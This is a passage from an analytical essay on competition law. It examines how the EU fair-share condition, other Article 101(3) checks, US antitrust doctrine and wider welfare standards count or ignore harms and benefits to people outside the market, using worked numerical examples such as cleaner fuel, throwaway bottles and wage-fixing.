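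Collective benefits reach people whether or not any buyer cares about them. Most drivers have little reason to pay more for cleaner fuel, because one car makes no noticeable difference to the air, but they would all breathe better air if every refinery switched to it. The Commission counts a collective benefit only to the extent that it reaches buyers in the relevant market, and only if those buyers overlap substantially with the people who benefit or are part of that group.

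Drivers also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can offset a higher fuel price. The Commission contrasts them with people who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton. Growing that cotton takes less water and fertiliser, but this benefits the area around the fields, where few of the buyers live. The benefit can therefore count only to the extent that buyers would pay more for the clothes.

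The same limit applies to benefits for future generations. The Commission accepts future benefits only to the extent that they will reach consumers in the relevant market, which might include a child who will one day buy fuel but not one who never will. Firms must also discount these benefits. At a rate of 5 percent, €1bn of avoided damage in 80 years is worth about €20m today, and only the part that goes to buyers counts.

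### The same benefit with a different overlap

Suppose a country's refineries agree to sell only a cleaner fuel. It costs €60m a year more to make, and drivers pay all of that. The cleaner air is worth €200m a year, spread evenly over everyone who breathes it. Drivers make up 40 percent of those people in the first column of the table, and 20 percent in the second because most people take the tram. In the third, the air improves only around an overseas refinery, where none of the drivers live.

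| Effect per year | Drivers get 40% | Drivers get 20% | Drivers get nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of cleaner air | €200m | €200m | €200m |
| Drivers' share of it | €80m | €40m | €0 |
| Extra cost of fuel | −€60m | −€60m | −€60m |
| **Net effect on drivers** | **+€20m** | **−€20m** | **−€60m** |
| **Net effect on everyone** | **+€140m** | **+€140m** | **+€140m** |
| Fair-share condition | Met | Not met | Not met |

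Firms may add the three kinds of benefit together. Let *U* be the use value to buyers, *N* their non-use value, *C* the whole collective benefit, *s* the buyers' share of it and *H* the harm to buyers. The agreement then meets the condition if

$$U + N + sC \geq H.$$

If there is no use or non-use value, drivers must receive at least 30 percent of the benefit from cleaner air. In the second column, the refineries could make up the shortfall by showing that drivers would pay €20m to improve other people's health. The survey would have to leave out the drivers' own health, which the €40m already covers. If drivers received all the benefit, cleaner air worth only €62m would be enough.

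The fair-share test is hardest to meet when a product has few users and harms many other people. An agreement to make private jets quieter would give passengers only a tiny share of the benefit, so it would pass the test only if they were willing to pay for people on the ground to sleep better.

This problem mostly does not arise in the Commission's own examples. In one, all washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which account for about 35 percent of sales. People who would have bought those models pay at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer recovers this in one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and the machines last at least five years. The Commission also counts the buyers' share of the environmental benefit, but the agreement would pass the fair-share test without it.

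In another example, firms selling 85 percent of the clothing in the EU agree to buy only from producers in developing countries that pay a minimum wage. Textile workers' pay rises by 20 percent on average, and estimates of the effect on clothing prices range from −0.5 to +0.8 percent. The Commission concludes that the agreement falls outside Article 101(1) because it hardly affects customers. If clothing prices had risen by 5 percent, the workers' raise would have counted only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it, as with the banana workers' wages.

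Bellis (2023) praises the Commission for writing a chapter on sustainability at all, but complains that it is suspicious of agreements that may raise prices. Both examples fit his description, since one saves buyers money in the end and the other costs them almost nothing.

### National departures from the rule

Some national authorities accept benefits that the Commission would leave out. According to Galli and Santoni, Britain's CMA, which is no longer bound by EU law, normally looks for benefits to the consumers who bear the harm, or to a group in a related market that substantially overlaps with them. It makes an exception for climate change agreements, where it counts environmental benefits to British consumers even in unrelated markets. If the €200m in the table consisted entirely of benefits to people in Britain from lower greenhouse gas emissions, the agreement in the second column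 would pass. But the exception does not cover benefits to people elsewhere, who receive much of the gain from lower emissions.

The ACM generally refers to the Commission's test, but its October 2023 policy makes an exception for agreements that reduce environmental damage. Buyers need not receive full compensation if the agreement efficiently helps meet an international or national sustainability requirement, or a concrete environmental policy goal. The fair share can then go to "society at large". The ACM also allowed Shell and TotalEnergies to jointly market carbon dioxide storage under the North Sea, because it found that the benefits to customers and society outweighed the harm from the lost competition.

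Austria wrote its exception into law in 2021. The law presumes that consumers receive a fair share if the benefits contribute substantially to "an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". The people who benefit need not buy the product or even live in Austria. An Austrian authority could count reduced fertiliser use on distant cotton fields as a benefit, but not better pay for the cotton pickers, because the Austrian guidelines exclude social benefits. They seem to exclude animal welfare too.

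Belgium's competition authority adopted guidelines in April 2026 that closely follow the Commission's approach. The authority counts benefits to buyers, but it allows the group that benefits to be much wider, provided it includes all the buyers who are harmed. This helps when a benefit, such as cleaner air, is spread across a whole population. The authority also asks for less evidence where the restriction is minimal and the gains are obviously larger.

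All four authorities were deciding which benefits to count, and Galli and Santoni describe no rule in any of the four countries for deducting an outsider's loss. An Austrian authority could perhaps consider some ecological losses, since an agreement that cut carbon emissions by flooding a valley might not contribute much to an ecologically sustainable economy overall. Lost jobs would be harder to include, because the exclusion of social aspects presumably applies to losses as well as benefits. Austria's presumption also removes a protection from buyers, who may end up worse off without full compensation. An authority that counts benefits outside the market but not losses there will approve more agreements, including some that do more harm than good.

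These differences matter most for agreements within one country, because national competition law can't be stricter or more lenient than Article 101 when an agreement may affect trade between member states.

A broader definition of consumers would cover both gains and losses. In May 2025 Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the Court of Justice, suggested in a case about FIFA that the term might include "anyone exposed to the relevant economic activity". The Court had not ruled when Galli and Santoni wrote. They welcome the idea because it would make wider benefits easier to count. But if people who live beside a factory are consumers, the firms in an agreement should also have to show that those people are no worse off. That would be a much larger change than supporters of green agreements have asked for.

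### When the public pays for a saving

Suppose a country's brewers agree to stop taking back empty bottles and to sell beer only in throwaway ones. This saves them €80m a year on washing and transport, which they could not have saved separately. They pass on €50m of it in lower prices. Beer drinkers who preferred returnable bottles lose €10m worth of choice, so buyers gain €40m overall. Local councils have to spend an extra €90m a year on collecting glass.

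The agreement meets the fair-share condition on the Commission's usual method, even though the councils' higher waste bill exceeds the combined gains of the brewers (€30m) and the drinkers (€40m). The method leaves out that bill because councils are not consumers of beer and a higher waste bill is not normally a harm to competition.

Beer drinkers also pay taxes, so, like the buyers who lived near the noisy plant, they could argue that this loss belongs in the calculation. One passage of Chapter 9 supports this argument, because it compares the benefits with "the harm caused by the agreement". But only the buyers' part of the bill would count. If they pay 40 percent of the taxes, their part is €36m and they still gain €4m overall. If they pay 60 percent, they make a net loss of €14m and the agreement fails. The result would again depend on the overlap between the two groups, and the agreement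 would be most likely to pass if none of the taxpayers who pay for the waste bought beer.

A court might instead reject the agreement under the efficiency condition, reasoning that €80m is not a saving if somebody else has to spend €90m. That seems right as economics, but the Commission lists lower production and distribution costs among the efficiencies firms may claim, and it does not tell them to subtract costs they have moved to the public.

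If a brewer dropped returnable bottles on its own, there would be no agreement to assess. Galli and Santoni stress that harm to the environment or society is outside competition law unless it comes with a restriction of competition or an abuse of dominance. A small firm can undercut greener rivals by breaking environmental rules without breaching Article 102.

### What the carmakers did wrong

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove much of this pollution by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. The driver has to refill the AdBlue tank, so a car that uses more of the fluid needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

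On 25 June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the official Polish summary of its decision. Most carmakers would have needed a tank of 8 to 10 litres, assuming that a car used 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km. The companies knew that using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions, but they signalled to one another that they would not try to do so. The coordination ended on 1 October 2014, when they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform tank size.

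The Commission treated this as a restriction by object because the companies had limited technical development, which Article 101(1) expressly mentions. It fined Volkswagen €502m and BMW €373m. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reported that Daimler had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727m. The Commission reduced all the fines by 20 percent because this was its first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development.

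Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the car's owner, so the decision protected many people who had bought nothing. But the European Commission did not have to show that anyone had breathed dirtier air. Its letter to the companies, *Case AT.40178* (2021), described the harm as less competition over tank sizes, refill ranges and exhaust cleaning, and less choice for customers. The actual tanks stayed much larger than those the companies had discussed, so the effect on the air may have been small. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* notes that the Commission also did not decide whether the cars met the legal emission limits. The Commission based the fines on sales of diesel cars.

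The letter also listed cooperation that the Commission's competition department saw no reason to act against. The companies could standardise the filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump and did not seem to make the exhaust dirtier. They could also prepare a common position on future emission laws, as long as they didn't use it to coordinate what they sold. Carmakers may therefore lobby together for a weaker emission limit, even if it would cause far more air pollution than a small tank.

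The fair-share condition would have given much weaker protection. The companies could have argued that smaller tanks made cars lighter and so saved fuel. Suppose the fuel saving was worth €30 a car to the buyer, while extra refills cost €10 and buyers would have paid €5 for cleaner exhaust. Buyers would then be €15 better off, even if the dirtier exhaust did €100 of harm to people on the pavement. The agreement would probably still have failed the indispensability condition, because each company could have fitted a small tank without asking the others.

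The Commission has since made this kind of case easier. Under its 2023 guidelines, firms restrict competition by object if they agree to do no more than the legal minimum when they could have cooperated on something more ambitious. The carmakers' pact not to advertise recycling had a similar effect. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *How could this happen?* that a carmaker has less reason to exceed the legal requirements if customers can't compare cars on recycling. In both cases the public depended on companies competing to do better than the law required. If no company would have done so even without an agreement, the agreement takes away nothing that this approach could protect.

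### Whether buyers should pay for other people's gains

The simplest argument for the overlap rule is that Article 101(3) promises consumers a fair share, and people who buy nothing are not consumers. According to Conventus Law, the Commission has maintained that it has no authority to count benefits to consumers outside the relevant market. Also, competition authorities are used to estimating prices and output but have little training in valuing something like a wetland. Galli and Santoni add that a vague standard would encourage firms to disguise price fixing as environmental policy.

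A more substantial argument is that if an agreement makes fuel more expensive, a low-income driver pays part of the cost of cleaner air for people who may be much richer. A parliament can tax fuel and use the revenue to compensate her, but the refineries are unelected and can't tax anyone else.

Jan Blockx's *Should European competition law only care about clean air for Europeans?*, published by Wolters Kluwer, criticised the rule as it appeared in the 2022 draft of the guidelines, which contained the same contrast between fuel and cotton. Blockx objected that an agreement could pass if it gave Europeans cleaner air but fail if it protected cotton pickers in India from hazardous chemicals. Likewise, a cleaner factory would count only if it stood in Europe, though pollution laws are often weaker abroad. He asked why European buyers should be compensated for ending a harm that their own demand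 for cheap clothes had caused. He thought competition law should count both kinds of benefit or leave both to legislators.

In a comment on the post, the lawyer Maurits Dolmans compared the buyer to someone who damages a bus and must repair it before claiming the right to ride. This is a good reply to the complaint that buyers would be paying for other people's gains. If the refineries added a surcharge to pay for an art museum, drivers would have a fair complaint. If the surcharge pays for removing the drivers' own pollution, the complaint is weaker, though a tax would still be a fairer way to collect the money. The overlap rule treats the two surcharges alike. (Other commenters proposed reading "fair share" as less than full compensation.)

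The argument from legal certainty is also weaker than it looks. In the fuel example, an authority that ignored the overlap would need to know only that cleaner air was worth more than €60m. Under the Commission's rule, it also has to estimate the drivers' share, and the result depends on whether that share is above or below 30 percent. The Commission admits that there is little experience of measuring collective benefits.

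Neither argument is a strong reason to ignore the losses of people who buy nothing. Blocking the brewers' agreement would cost beer drinkers €40m a year, but they would lose only a saving that councils were paying for. The councils' loss would also be easier to measure than most benefits of cleaner air, because the councils would have the invoices.

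## Other legal checks that can catch the uncounted harms

Defenders of the fair-share condition can reasonably tell the councils, the growers and the small helmet maker that it is only one of four conditions, and that firms need to meet them only if their agreement restricts competition. A loss that the fair-share calculation leaves out can therefore still cause the agreement to fail at another step. These other checks protect excluded rivals fairly well. They protect workers and suppliers less well, especially when the agreement has a real benefit, and do very little for people who live next to the plant.

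### Restrictions that need not raise prices

On 13 June 2001 the five companies that ran the Dutch mobile phone networks met and discussed, among other things, cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up customers to monthly subscriptions. Together they had the whole market, and nobody else had a licence to build a network. The Dutch competition authority fined them. A Dutch appeal court then doubted whether this could be a restriction by object, because the talks concerned dealers' commissions rather than the prices callers paid.

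In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice (also called the Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU) held that a restriction by object needs no direct link to consumer prices. It said that Article 101 protects "the structure of the market and thus competition as such", as well as the immediate interests of competitors and consumers. The talks at issue only had to be capable of restricting competition. Their actual effects would matter for the size of a fine or for damages.

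In the dealers' case, the judges also accepted the Dutch government's view that commission was a decisive factor in the price callers paid, so the case was not only about the dealers. But they said the broader principle held "in any event", so it doesn't depend on the link between commission and price. The later decisions on no-poach agreements and buyer cartels fit it too.

The prohibition therefore covers workers and suppliers whose buyers have stopped competing for them, as well as rivals whom a joint scheme keeps out. It does not cover losses that don't come from a restriction of competition, such as the effect of a plant closure on a town. Its protection of workers and suppliers is also only provisional. Once an authority has proved the restriction, the firms can invoke Article 101(3), and the harm to people in the market the restriction damaged may then go uncounted.

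A passage in the CJEU's *European Superleague Company* judgment (2023) might let courts count these harms. The judges said that, under the efficiency condition, an agreement's gains must make up for the disadvantages it causes for competition. If competition includes competition for workers, a court could tell the exporters in the wage example that a small product improvement doesn't make up for ending all rivalry over pay in a town. This is probably the best argument for workers within the four conditions. However, the judges wrote about disadvantages for competition, not lost income, and didn't explain how to weigh those disadvantages against the gains.

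Some restrictions are never tested against the four conditions. If a deal is harmless overall, a restriction within it also falls outside the prohibition, provided that it is directly related to the deal, objectively necessary for it and proportionate. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. The European Commission does not weigh benefits against harms at this stage. Suppose the owner of an engineering firm sells it and promises not to hire back its staff for a year. If the buyer would not otherwise have taken the risk, the promise may well be lawful, and nobody has to consider what the staff lost. Delivery Hero and Glovo tried an argument of this kind and failed, but a better-drafted clause could succeed.

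### Looking for a milder agreement

The indispensability test can help people whom the fair-share test does not count, without anyone measuring their loss. The European Commission first asks whether the agreement itself is reasonably necessary for the benefits, and then asks the same about each restriction in it. It applies a stricter test to more severe restrictions.

In the jam example, €20 of the cooperative's €60 discount reflected the lower cost of delivering to one warehouse. The jam makers could share the warehouse and still negotiate prices separately, so they don't need joint price talks to get the €20 saving, and the cooperative might keep the other €40. The helmet makers could split the cost of certification in proportion to sales, so that the small maker pays about €40,000 a year instead of €1.2m. The condition can also limit how long a restriction lasts. If two engineering firms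 recover the cost of training someone in nine months, a promise not to hire each other's trainees for two years is fifteen months too long.

The Commission does not look very hard for alternatives, though. It says it will not second-guess the firms' business judgment and will intervene only where it is reasonably clear that realistic and attainable alternatives exist. An outsider who wants to rely on the condition has to propose a workable alternative, often without seeing the firms' accounts. The firms then have to explain why that alternative would be significantly less efficient.

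A more basic limit is that the alternative has to be less restrictive of competition. The CJEU said in *European Superleague* that a court may not otherwise choose between the agreement and an alternative according to which is more desirable. Suppose the two manufacturers who share a new plant could close their old plants over five years instead of one, giving the towns time to adjust. If competition between them is the same either way, indispensability gives a court no reason to insist on the slower closure. Nor could the court require the brewers to pay for collecting the throwaway bottles. That would be fairer to the councils but would not increase competition in beer.

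### Competition that has to remain

The no-elimination condition is the only one of the four that puts rivalry ahead of efficiency outright. The European Commission looks at how much competition existed before the agreement, how much the agreement removes and whether new competitors could enter the market. An agreement can fail the condition even if it eliminates only price competition or only innovation competition.

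In one of its examples, shipping firms with more than 70 percent of a market coordinate their schedules and tariffs. Prices rise by 30 to 100 percent, yet the firms lose few customers and no new competitor enters, so the agreement fails this check. In another, a maker of electrical appliances with 65 percent of the market forms a joint venture with a firm that has 5 percent and has invented a better motor. The venture gets an exclusive licence to the motor. The Commission thinks competition would probably survive, because a large foreign manufacturer has just bought another small firm and is likely to use it to enter the market.

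An authority can reason in the same way about an excluded rival. The small helmet maker sells less than 1 percent of all helmets. If it closes, three large makers still compete, so they have probably not eliminated competition. The answer might change if the small maker was the only one working on a cheaper process or a new design, because much of the competition in innovation would then come from it. But someone would have to prove that with the same poor evidence that made the fair-share calculation uncertain.

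The condition works much better against firms that can decide who enters the market. The CJEU said FIFA and UEFA's unchecked power of approval allowed them to prevent all competition from other organisers, which was enough to rule out an exemption. A rule that applies equally to everyone and incidentally drives one small firm out of the market is harder to challenge.

Whether the condition protects workers depends largely on what counts as a "product". The Commission already applies the condition to the markets in which firms buy supplies. By the same logic, a no-hire agreement among all the hospitals in a town should fail because it ends competition for nurses, however much patients gain. If one large hospital stayed out, the result would be much less certain. The condition does not help the councils with the glass bill, because the brewers still compete with one another.

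### Public-interest rules that avoid the four conditions

Some agreements escape the prohibition because they serve the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that the Dutch bar could forbid its members to form partnerships with accountants, although this kept a new kind of firm off the market. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), it applied the same reasoning to the Olympic anti-doping rules, which two swimmers had challenged after being banned. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2024), the Court thereby refused a general immunity for "purely sporting" rules, so a sports body has to justify them case by case.

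The agreement must pursue a legitimate objective, the restriction must be necessary for it, and the effects on competition must be proportionate to it. Nobody has to show that consumers receive a fair share. The CJEU counts athletes' health among the aims of the anti-doping rules, though it would be hard to fit into a calculation of benefits to ticket buyers. Benefits to workers or the general public can therefore count under this route without an estimate of what customers would pay for them.

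The exception can also make it easier to impose costs on outsiders. The CJEU's *ROGON and Others* (2026) concerned the German football association's rules on players' agents, who do not belong to the association. The Court held in July that the exception can cover such rules even though they affect outsiders, reasoning that clubs, players and agents all depend on an attractive sport and that regulating it may require rules with effects beyond the membership. A court can also assess provisions with a common purpose together rather than one by one. The requirement of proportionality protects the agents, but it concerns competition in their market and not directly their incomes. A week later the Court left FIFA's own rules for agents to national judges too, as MLex's *National courts must assess FIFA agent rules' compliance with EU law* (2026) reported.

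Since *European Superleague*, the Wouters exception has not been available for restrictions by object. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains that a court must now decide whether an agreement is such a restriction before it considers the exception. In the Portuguese football case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that an aim that favours competition, such as stable squads for a fair season, can help show that an agreement is not a restriction by object. It treated the pursuit of a legitimate aim that is neutral for competition as a fundamentally different situation. Clean air and safe workplaces would usually be neutral aims.

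The same judgment widened the route in another respect, by opening it to agreements that firms reach together with their association. The Portuguese authority and the European Commission had wanted to reserve it for rules that an association adopts.

The limit stops employers from presenting a wage cartel as public policy, and incumbents from presenting a boycott that way. But it can block agreements that do a lot of good. Suppose every maker of a solvent that poisons groundwater agrees to stop selling it. A court might treat that as an agreement to limit output, which the makers would have to justify under Article 101(3). The benefit to people who drink the water would then count only to the extent that they also buy the solvent, or that buyers would pay to protect them.

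### Whether cheap products can excuse low pay

Suppose several supermarket chains agree not to hire one another's warehouse staff. Lower staff turnover reduces food waste, which saves shoppers €4m a year, and the chains could not have achieved this in a less restrictive way. The warehouse staff lose €3m in pay in one version of the example and €10m in the other. Whether the agreement is lawful depends on how a court treats gains and losses in different markets.

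| What the court does | Workers lose €3m, shoppers gain €4m | Workers lose €10m, shoppers gain €4m |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only shoppers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adds up both markets | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Keeps the markets separate | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Cross-market balancing means excusing harm in one market because of gains in another. It treats workers better than a test that ignores them, because it counts their loss. But it still allows low wages to be excused whenever shoppers gain more from cheap groceries than workers lose. Workers have protection that customers' savings cannot outweigh only if the court assesses each market separately.

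The European Commission's same-market rule, on which the three Commission officials relied to protect workers, may not keep the effects on workers and shoppers separate. The same paragraph of the 2004 guidelines also says that purchasing agreements may affect only consumers downstream, and that an authority must then assess the effect on those consumers. Hiring is purchasing labour, so the supermarkets could argue that only the shoppers' €4m matters. The officials' view fits *T-Mobile* better, because the restriction is in the market for workers, though the supermarkets' view arguably fits the wording of the guidelines better.

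American law has an older rule against using gains in one market to justify harm in another. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two of the largest banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge, which would have given them at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the area. They argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that it would let every firm in an industry keep merging until it was as big as the leader. The wording of the Clayton Act supported the decision, because the Act protects competition in "any line of commerce". The Sherman Act, which governs agreements, has no such phrase, but the Court took a similar view of agreements in *Topco* (1972), saying that such a trade-off was for Congress to make.

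*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) did not overrule any of this. The Court treated shops and cardholders as customers in one market, so it did not have to balance two markets against each other. The majority confined this approach to platforms that bring two sides together in a single transaction, so it wouldn't apply to a supermarket and its warehouse staff. But a ride-hailing company could try to use it. If drivers and passengers are two sides of one market, a court would have to consider fares as well as drivers' lower pay before finding harm to competition.

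The Court came closest to deciding the question in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The National Collegiate Athletic Association runs American college sport, and its members had agreed to limit what they gave student athletes. It argued that the limits, which harmed athletes, benefited fans who value amateur sport. Some outside groups argued that the Court should not weigh harm in a labour market against benefits in a product market at all. The justices noted this argument but did not rule on it, because the athletes had not pursued it. The Court ruled unanimously for the athletes on limits to education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships, because those limits were much stricter than the NCAA needed to keep college sport distinct from professional sport. A check similar to indispensability therefore protected the athletes.

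Justice Kavanaugh went further in a separate opinion, comparing the NCAA to restaurants that agree to cut cooks' wages because customers prefer food from low-paid cooks. *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023) concerned McDonald's restaurants that had promised not to hire one another's workers. A lower court threw out the workers' claim, partly because the franchise system increased the output of burgers. A federal appeals court revived it, ruling that benefits to consumers do not justify holding down workers' pay. That court covers only three states, so the question remains open elsewhere.

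Under the American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, benefits to competition among sellers do not justify a merger that harms competition among buyers, including employers. Both agencies kept the guidelines in force in early 2025, but they do not bind courts or cover ordinary agreements.

Judges have good reason to avoid balancing, since they have no obvious way to decide how many cheap groceries make up for a warehouse worker's lost pay. A firm accused of underpaying people can also nearly always find a customer who benefited. But strict separation would also block an agreement that cost workers €10,000 and saved shoppers €50m. In their 2010 merger guidelines, the agencies compromised by agreeing to consider gains in another market if these were inextricably linked to the harm. A narrow exception like this seems sensible if the gains are far larger than the harm and the firms have to prove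 them.

### Safety as a benefit that American courts leave out

The American test can also leave out benefits. An ethical rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. As Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the Supreme Court refused to consider this defence in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. In passing the Act, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. A court applying the rule of reason could therefore ask whether the ban helped or hurt competition, but not whether competition itself was dangerous.

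Suppose the rule raises engineers' fees by €5m a year and prevents bridge failures that would have done €50m of harm to drivers. The court would not count the €50m as a reason to end competition over fees. The engineers would have to argue that safety improves competition, for instance by showing that clients get a better product and can compare engineers more easily. That argument is plausible for a technical standard that buyers find useful, but much less so for a ban on discussing price. Drivers who did not hire the engineer are in the same position as the residents near the noisy plant, except that the court ignores a gain to them rather than a harm.

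European law is more open to such a defence in principle. In *ROGON*, the CJEU recalled that the public-interest exception could cover professional bodies' rules on minimum fees. American judges would be very unlikely to accept such rules on safety grounds. But the EU exception can cover a fee rule only if the rule is not a restriction by object, and rules about prices often are. If the engineers' rule were one, they might have to show under Article 101(3) that their clients, not just the drivers, received enough of the benefit.

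Felstead, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thinks the engineers' case would also count against AI developers who agreed to pause their work for safety reasons. He concedes that a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The engineers had made a similar argument on a smaller scale, since many people who use a bridge did not pay for it.

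### Who can sue

Authorities can't enforce these legal checks in every case, so a worker or a town may have to sue. American law offers triple damages but limits who can claim them. In *Brunswick* (1977), a maker of bowling equipment had taken over failing bowling centres and kept them open. Rival centres sued for the profits they would have made if the failing ones had closed. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because more competition had caused their loss. A claimant must show "antitrust injury", which is harm of the kind the law is meant to prevent, caused by whatever makes the conduct unlawful.

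The rule is sensible in the bowling case, and it excludes an ordinary competitor's complaint about losing customers. Workers whose employers fixed their wages can meet it, as can suppliers who sold to a buyer cartel. People less directly affected have more trouble. In *Associated General Contractors* (1983), a carpenters' union alleged that an association of building firms had pressed customers to hire non-union contractors. The Court held that the union could not sue for damages, partly because it was neither a consumer nor a competitor in the market where the alleged restraint operated. Damages are also limited to injury to "business or property", so a private claimant cannot recover for harm to their health from dirtier air.

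The European right to damages is wider, though courts do not triple the award. In *Courage* (2001), the Court of Justice said that any individual can claim for loss caused by a breach of Article 101. The claimant was a pub tenant who had signed the contract he was challenging. In *Kone* (2014), the Austrian railways had bought lifts from a firm outside a lift cartel. They argued that the cartel had let this firm charge more too, and the Court held that they could claim the difference from the cartel's members.

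*Otis* (2019) went further still. The province of Upper Austria, which had neither bought nor sold lifts, had given cheap loans for building homes, whose size depended on construction costs. The same lift cartel had raised those costs, so the province lent more than it otherwise would have and lost the interest it could have earned elsewhere. The Court held that people who are not suppliers or customers in the affected market must also be able to claim if they prove the loss and its cause. On that reasoning, a worker, a ruined supplier or a local council could have a claim.

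The councils in the brewers' example look a lot like Upper Austria, but they can claim for their €90m bill only if the agreement is unlawful. If it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3), it is lawful and they get nothing. They could try to show that it fails the indispensability condition because each brewer could have made the same saving alone. The brewers would then reply that each of them would have dropped returnable bottles anyway, so the councils would have faced the same bill without the agreement.

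## Wider welfare tests and what each would count

The councils would have a better chance of recovering their €90m if the law counted that cost when deciding whether the brewers' agreement was lawful. Several proposed tests would count gains and losses to more people than the fair-share condition does. Most come from an American dispute over the consumer welfare standard, so they were usually written with mergers and the Sherman Act in mind, not Article 101(3).

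The tests that add up money differ only in whom they include and how heavily. If *g* is the gain or loss of group *i* and *w* the weight it receives, an agreement passes when

$$\sum_i w_i g_i \geq 0.$$

The fair-share condition gives buyers a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero.

### Total welfare

A total welfare test adds firms' profits to buyers' gains. The economist Oliver Williamson set out the trade-off between a merger's higher prices and its cost savings in 1968. Suppose two firms sell ten million units at €10 each, which is what each unit costs to make. They merge, raise the price to €11 and sell nine million. Buyers lose €9.5m, made up of €9m in higher payments and €0.5m in lost benefit from the units they no longer buy. If the merger also cuts costs by 10 cents a unit, the firms gain €9.9m. Total welfare then rises by €0.4m, even though the price rises by 10 percent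 and unit costs fall by only 1 percent.

The €9m cancels out because it only moves from buyers to firms. This reasoning rests on Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, under which a change is efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do so (Hovenkamp 2021). Robert Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* made "consumer welfare" the slogan of American antitrust. He used the phrase to mean roughly this total for buyers and firms, so a merger that raises prices for every consumer can still increase consumer welfare in his sense.

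Canada came close to applying such a test to mergers. According to the OECD's *The Consumer Welfare Standard* (2023), a background paper for competition officials, the Canadian tribunal allowed Superior Propane to buy a competing distributor despite expected price rises. The tribunal estimated savings of about C$29.2m a year and put the value of lost sales at C$3m. An appeal court told it to reconsider, partly because many propane customers had low incomes. The tribunal then gave their losses extra weight, but found that no reasonable weight changed the result. Canada abolished this efficiency defence in December 2023.

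The "total welfare" test usually covers less than its name suggests. The OECD notes that authorities using it rarely consider labour markets, and that a saving from lower pay could count as an efficiency. In the household-product example, buyers gain €2m, the manufacturers gain €4m and the entrant loses €1m, a net gain of €5m. Workers and suppliers together lose €5m, so including them brings the total to zero. The narrow version of the test shows a surplus only because it counts the money the manufacturers took from workers and suppliers but leaves out what those groups lost.

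### Trading partners and workers

A trading-partner test counts effects on everyone who buys from or sells to the parties, including employees, but leaves out the parties' own profits. Kirkwood, in *Antitrust's Fairness Goal*, defends this as what Congress intended. He argues that legislators never mentioned consumer welfare and wanted to stop trusts from taking wealth from both consumers and suppliers. *The Fundamental Goal of Antitrust* (2008) likewise treats protecting suppliers as the mirror image of protecting consumers. Hemphill and Rose take much the same position on mergers.

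Under this test, the household-product agreement causes a loss of €3m. But these writers are concerned with firms that use market power against the people they deal with, so the cause of the pay cut matters. If the manufacturers agreed to hold wages down, the workers' €3m counts. If the new design simply needs less skilled labour, each firm could have made the same change alone, and it is doubtful that the loss would count.

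The result also depends on whether an authority adds the groups' gains and losses together. If the new design were worth €1.20 more to each buyer instead of €0.70, buyers would gain €7m and the trading partners as a whole would be €2m better off. An authority that treated harm to any one group as enough reason to object would still do so, because the workers would still lose €3m.

Other proposals would count harm to workers separately. Marinescu and Posner (2020), in *Why has Antitrust Law Failed Workers?*, argue that most labour markets are far from competitive because workers cannot credibly threaten to leave for a better-paid job. BloombergQuint's *Antitrust Law Gets a Chicago School Makeover* (2018) describes a proposal by Posner and co-authors that officials reviewing a merger should look directly at its effect on worker welfare, regardless of the product's price. Like Aresu and colleagues,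 Posner (2023) says that employers' monopsony power can also harm consumers.

In *Worker Welfare and Antitrust*, Hovenkamp (2023) argues that this debate concentrates on the smaller problem. Most labour is a variable cost, so a cartel that cuts output usually cuts jobs as well. He therefore wants competition law to aim for higher output, which benefits both workers and customers. He criticises the political right for counting profits as consumer welfare, and the left for being hostile to large firms even when their size lowers costs.

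His argument works well for the local sellers in the wage example, who halved their workforce and raised their price. It works less well for the household-product workers. The manufacturers sell ten million units before and after the agreement, so a test based on output would find no harm in a €3m pay cut. The test also wouldn't have helped a software engineer whose employer agreed not to compete for staff but sold just as many programs.

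### Protecting the competitive process

Some critics would have courts stop calculating welfare. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argues in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2018) that courts should decide whether conduct is part of ordinary competition or is meant to "suppress or even destroy competition", a phrase from a 1918 Supreme Court case. He compares judges to football referees, who can call a foul without measuring whether it made the fans happier. Judges would consider who is complaining, how powerful the accused firm is, what it did, whether competition suffered, and whether the conduct threatens political values, for instance by entrenching an influential oligopoly.

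In *The Effective Competition Standard*, Steinbaum and Stucke propose that agencies and courts preserve competitive market structures that protect people throughout the supply chain, keep opportunities open for competitors, promote individual autonomy and well-being, and disperse private power. Substantially reducing competition would be enough to break the law, and nobody would have to prove harm to consumers or weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

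The economist Shapiro (2022) also favours the name "protecting competition standard" but means something milder by it. He sees nothing wrong with a market of a few large firms if they reached that position through legitimate competition, and he warns against policies that stop firms from using economies of scale.

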